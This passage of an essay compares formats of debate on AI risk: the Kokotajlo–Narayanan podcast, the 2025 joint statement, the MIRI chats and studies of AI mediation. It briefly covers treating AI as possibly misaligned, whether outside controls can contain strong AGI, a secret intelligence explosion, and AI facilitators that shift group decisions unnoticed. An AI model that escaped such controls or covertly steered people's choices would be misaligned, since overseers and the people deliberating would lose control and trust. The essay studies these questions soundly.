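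The Undark podcast episode went similarly. Kokotajlo described how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence less than a year later. Narayanan said this was possible but unlikely. When Kokotajlo asked for a number, Narayanan put the chance of AGI by 2029 or 2030 at 1 percent at most, and said he found one in a million more believable than 50 percent. Kokotajlo's own estimate was 50 percent by the end of 2027. Unlike someone reading an essay, Kokotajlo was then able to ask whether "possible" had meant something like one in a million, when he might have taken it to mean 10 percent.

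Despite this gap, Kokotajlo and Narayanan both supported laws that would make companies report their progress towards AGI. The host, Brooke Borel, suggested that they might also agree that alignment matters little before AGI and a great deal afterwards. Kokotajlo agreed, but Narayanan objected that if people ever had to rely on alignment to keep them safe, they would already have lost. Kokotajlo liked this, and wondered aloud whether two years at OpenAI had lowered his standards. Borel's guess was wrong, but Narayanan's objection to it revealed a view the two men shared.

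At the end, Kokotajlo and Narayanan both said they had agreed more than they expected to, which is not the same as converging. Borel had asked them about catastrophe beforehand, in separate interviews. Kokotajlo gave a 20 percent chance that AI would kill everyone and a 70 percent chance of some sort of catastrophe, and Narayanan simply said no. Borel did not ask again after they had talked. The two hosts did describe a change. Anna Rothschild, who had thought the fears were overblown, ended up slightly more scared, while Borel, who had started out more nervous, felt a bit better.

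A conversation can be harder to follow for people who come to it later. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* describes their discussion as surprisingly difficult to condense. It aimed for statements that could stand alone, but Narayanan's seemed to depend on their context.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor preferred a moderator

When Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Alexander, they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations in about a year, and they offered to have more. Their reasons, given in AI as Normal Technology, were that people understand each other much more easily when they talk in real time, and that participants find it easier to ask stupid questions because they talk in private and edit the conversation before publishing it.

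A debater who doesn't know what an opponent means by "AGI" may be too embarrassed to ask in front of a thousand people, and may then spend an hour arguing against the wrong claim. Editing the exchange before publication removes most of that embarrassment, but readers of the finished version cannot tell how often the speakers misunderstood each other or which of them conceded.

The two men were describing their own experience, and they did not report that anyone had changed their estimate of the risk. The clearest concession they mentioned was about a forecast of AI up to 2026 that Kokotajlo had published in 2021. On a podcast with one of them, he acknowledged that his predictions about AI's effects on society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction, though they considered his technical predictions eerily accurate.

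### The joint statement of November 2025

Nicholas Carlini brought the two teams together and wrote the first draft of their statement. He based it on conversations with the others at the CSET workshop, at the Curve and elsewhere. The Curve is a conference that the Golden Gate Institute for AI took over to connect people who don't normally talk to each other. The other authors rewrote the draft a few times until they were satisfied that it represented their views, and Asterisk published the result.

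Besides the near-term forecasts, the authors agreed on several policies. They wrote that because nobody has solved alignment, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also wrote that alignment should never be the only safeguard. They opposed giving current AIs autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also thought it was generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

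Their most striking agreement was about a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI rapidly improves itself without outsiders knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would go so far, but they agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it.

Agreement probably also came easily because most of these measures impose a small enough burden that people with very different estimates of the risk can support them. The authors did not discuss whether to slow or halt AI development, whether to restrict open models, or what governments should do if they discovered a secret intelligence explosion. Cotra and Narayanan had argued about the first two in April. Narayanan thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy by imposing heavy restrictions over speculative risks, and Cotra was torn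 about open models.

The authors also gave no probability of catastrophe. They still disagreed about how to control strong AGI, which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor trust controls outside the AI to provide much of the protection. The "AI 2027" authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, so they consider alignment essential. Even the agreement about critical systems covered only current AIs. According to a footnote, the "AI 2027" authors might later hand over important decisions to AIs rigorously shown to be safe.

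The drafting may not have produced much of this agreement. Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already agreed, on the podcast a year earlier, that companies should be open about their progress and that nobody should want to depend on alignment alone. Carlini's procedure turned such scattered remarks into commitments that policymakers can quote, which is useful but different from changing the participants' minds.

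### Moderated chats and invented dialogues

Soares did less as a moderator in 2021 than Carlini did as a drafter. During the first session between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he kept track of the time and suggested that they clarify one of Ngo's summaries before the break. Yudkowsky had argued that humanity's survival depends on a "pivotal act", an action that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. After the session, Soares suggested that a possible crux was whether any AI capable of such an act would by default try to steer the future. Ngo accepted this as a crux for some pivotal acts but not all. Ngo and Yudkowsky began arranging their next session themselves.

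The discussion stayed polite and orderly but did not resolve the main disagreement. Soares was not neutral, since he worked with Yudkowsky, shared most of his views, and argued for them in the later exchange with Shah.

MIRI published the chats in what it called a "deliberately highly unedited and raw" form, correcting typos and moving a few messages for clarity. Yudkowsky has also written both sides of invented dialogues, such as one from 2008 in which a Believer and a Skeptic watch the first humans. An invented dialogue is shorter and easier to follow, and a good author can give the opponent strong arguments, but the opponent can raise only objections the author has thought of.

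During the first session, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarise Ngo's position. Yudkowsky replied, "I'm not sure I could summarize your position in a non-straw way." If he had been writing a dialogue instead, he would have had to invent Ngo's lines despite that doubt.

Ngo also made at least one point that Yudkowsky took up. Ngo said that people cannot inherit what their parents learned, so each person has to work out much about the world for themselves. He argued that this "genetic bottleneck" made humans better at unfamiliar tasks and more inclined to pursue goals, and that an AI trained differently might therefore become very intelligent without being so driven. Yudkowsky agreed about humans, and less than an hour later he mentioned the bottleneck while explaining which kinds of AI might become dangerous more slowly. He did not accept Ngo's hopeful conclusion, because he thought any AI useful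 enough to save the world would be much riskier. Tallinn, who was reading along, said the point was new to him.

The log also records a misunderstanding that took Ngo and Yudkowsky days to fix. Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as believing that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to lying down and dying, and that he meant techniques were not currently on course to be good enough. Ngo's next version still contained the word "will", and Yudkowsky objected again before they settled on "on our current trajectory". The difference matters because people have a reason to try only if failure is not certain. An author who knew what he meant would probably never have thought to write this misunderstanding into a dialogue, so readers who shared it would not have discovered their mistake.

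Real transcripts can also mislead. Yudkowsky warned in a preface that he had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, while Ngo had arrived with questions, so Yudkowsky often seemed to be dodging them. He also asked readers not to describe any argument in the log as his main one, because he had chosen his arguments to suit Ngo and would have made different ones to someone else.

The logs are also long. In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, a reader put them at 198,846 words, which would take more than 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The same reader admired their openness and asked whether anyone planned to summarise them. Another reader wrote that the newer dialogues had left them less sure what "corrigibility" meant. This may be progress if the word was unclear all along. Still, a newcomer could learn the basic argument far more quickly from an invented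 dialogue.

### Experiments on speaking, writing and mediation

The AI debates offer no controlled comparison of speech and writing, but psychologists have run one on other subjects. In *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026) randomly assigned people who disagreed about issues such as legalising drugs to discuss them aloud or in writing. Across the first three sets of experiments, the typical speaker reported more mutual understanding than about two-thirds of the writers. Speakers also reported less conflict. On one campus, speakers judged their partner's opinion more accurately than writers did.

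Speaking also moved people's opinions further towards their partner's, but this effect was about a third as large as the effect on understanding. In the recorded AI debates, too, participants seem to have understood each other better in conversation but changed their credences little.

Narayanan and Kapoor had credited having both people present at once. One of the experiments varied this separately and found no clear difference between immediate and delayed replies, although it was too small to rule out a moderate one. The voice itself may matter more. If so, typed chat was a poor format for the 2021 discussions, even though the participants replied at once. Most people would probably have made the same choice, since 84 percent of those Bevis and colleagues asked preferred to write when they expected disagreement.

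Publishing a transcript may lose some of the benefit of spoken conversation. Outside observers who listened to recorded conversations perceived more understanding and less conflict than those who read the words. Readers of the Cotra and Narayanan conversation may therefore think it went worse than listeners would.

The evidence on moderators is less encouraging. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. Together, the facts favoured one city, but each person received a share that favoured another. Some groups had no help, some saw a message urging them to share what they knew, and others had a human or an AI facilitator. The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved their decisions. A moderator who draws out every argument may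 similarly fail to bring people debating AI risk closer to agreement.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three spend five minutes deciding how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, yet participants preferred having them and said they felt more included, although they did not take part more equally. The facilitators also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Debaters' stated preference for moderated conversation is therefore weak evidence that it brings them closer together. A mediator can also influence what a group settles on without anyone noticing. Whoever writes a first draft, as Carlini did, has an obvious opportunity to do the same, though his co-authors' repeated revisions were a reasonable safeguard.

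Mediators who draft a text have had better results. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI system built at Google DeepMind. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses those rankings to pick the best. The members then vote, criticise the winner and vote on revised versions. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided than before.

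Carlini and his co-authors followed a similar cycle of drafting, criticism and revision. The experiments suggest that this process can change opinions as well as record them, at least among members of the public who spend about 15 minutes on a question. People who have written books and long essays about AI may be much harder to persuade.

### Differences other than format

The AI records differ in many ways besides their format. The Toronto speakers were trying to win a vote, while Carlini's group was looking for common ground and would have had nothing to publish if it had found none. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a technology that did not exist, whereas the 2025 teams could look at the same models. Kokotajlo and Narayanan had been talking for a year by the time of the joint statement, and those earlier conversations may explain some of its success. People who agree to a moderated conversation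 are probably also more willing to listen than those who don't.

Researchers could separate these influences by asking pairs of opponents how likely they think AI catastrophe is, randomly assigning each pair to a written, live or mediated debate, and asking again a month later. The 2023 collaboration came closest to this design, but all its participants used the same combination of forum posts and calls.

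Opponents in other fields have converged when they had new data. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute over whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when the faces belong to minorities in their own community. Language models set out the competing claims and suggested experiments, which researchers from both camps refined and ran. The overestimates were larger for local minorities, and the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the data. The study did not compare this method with others, so the AI assistance may have contributed little. Opponents in the AI debate can test present systems together, but not their forecasts for 2100.
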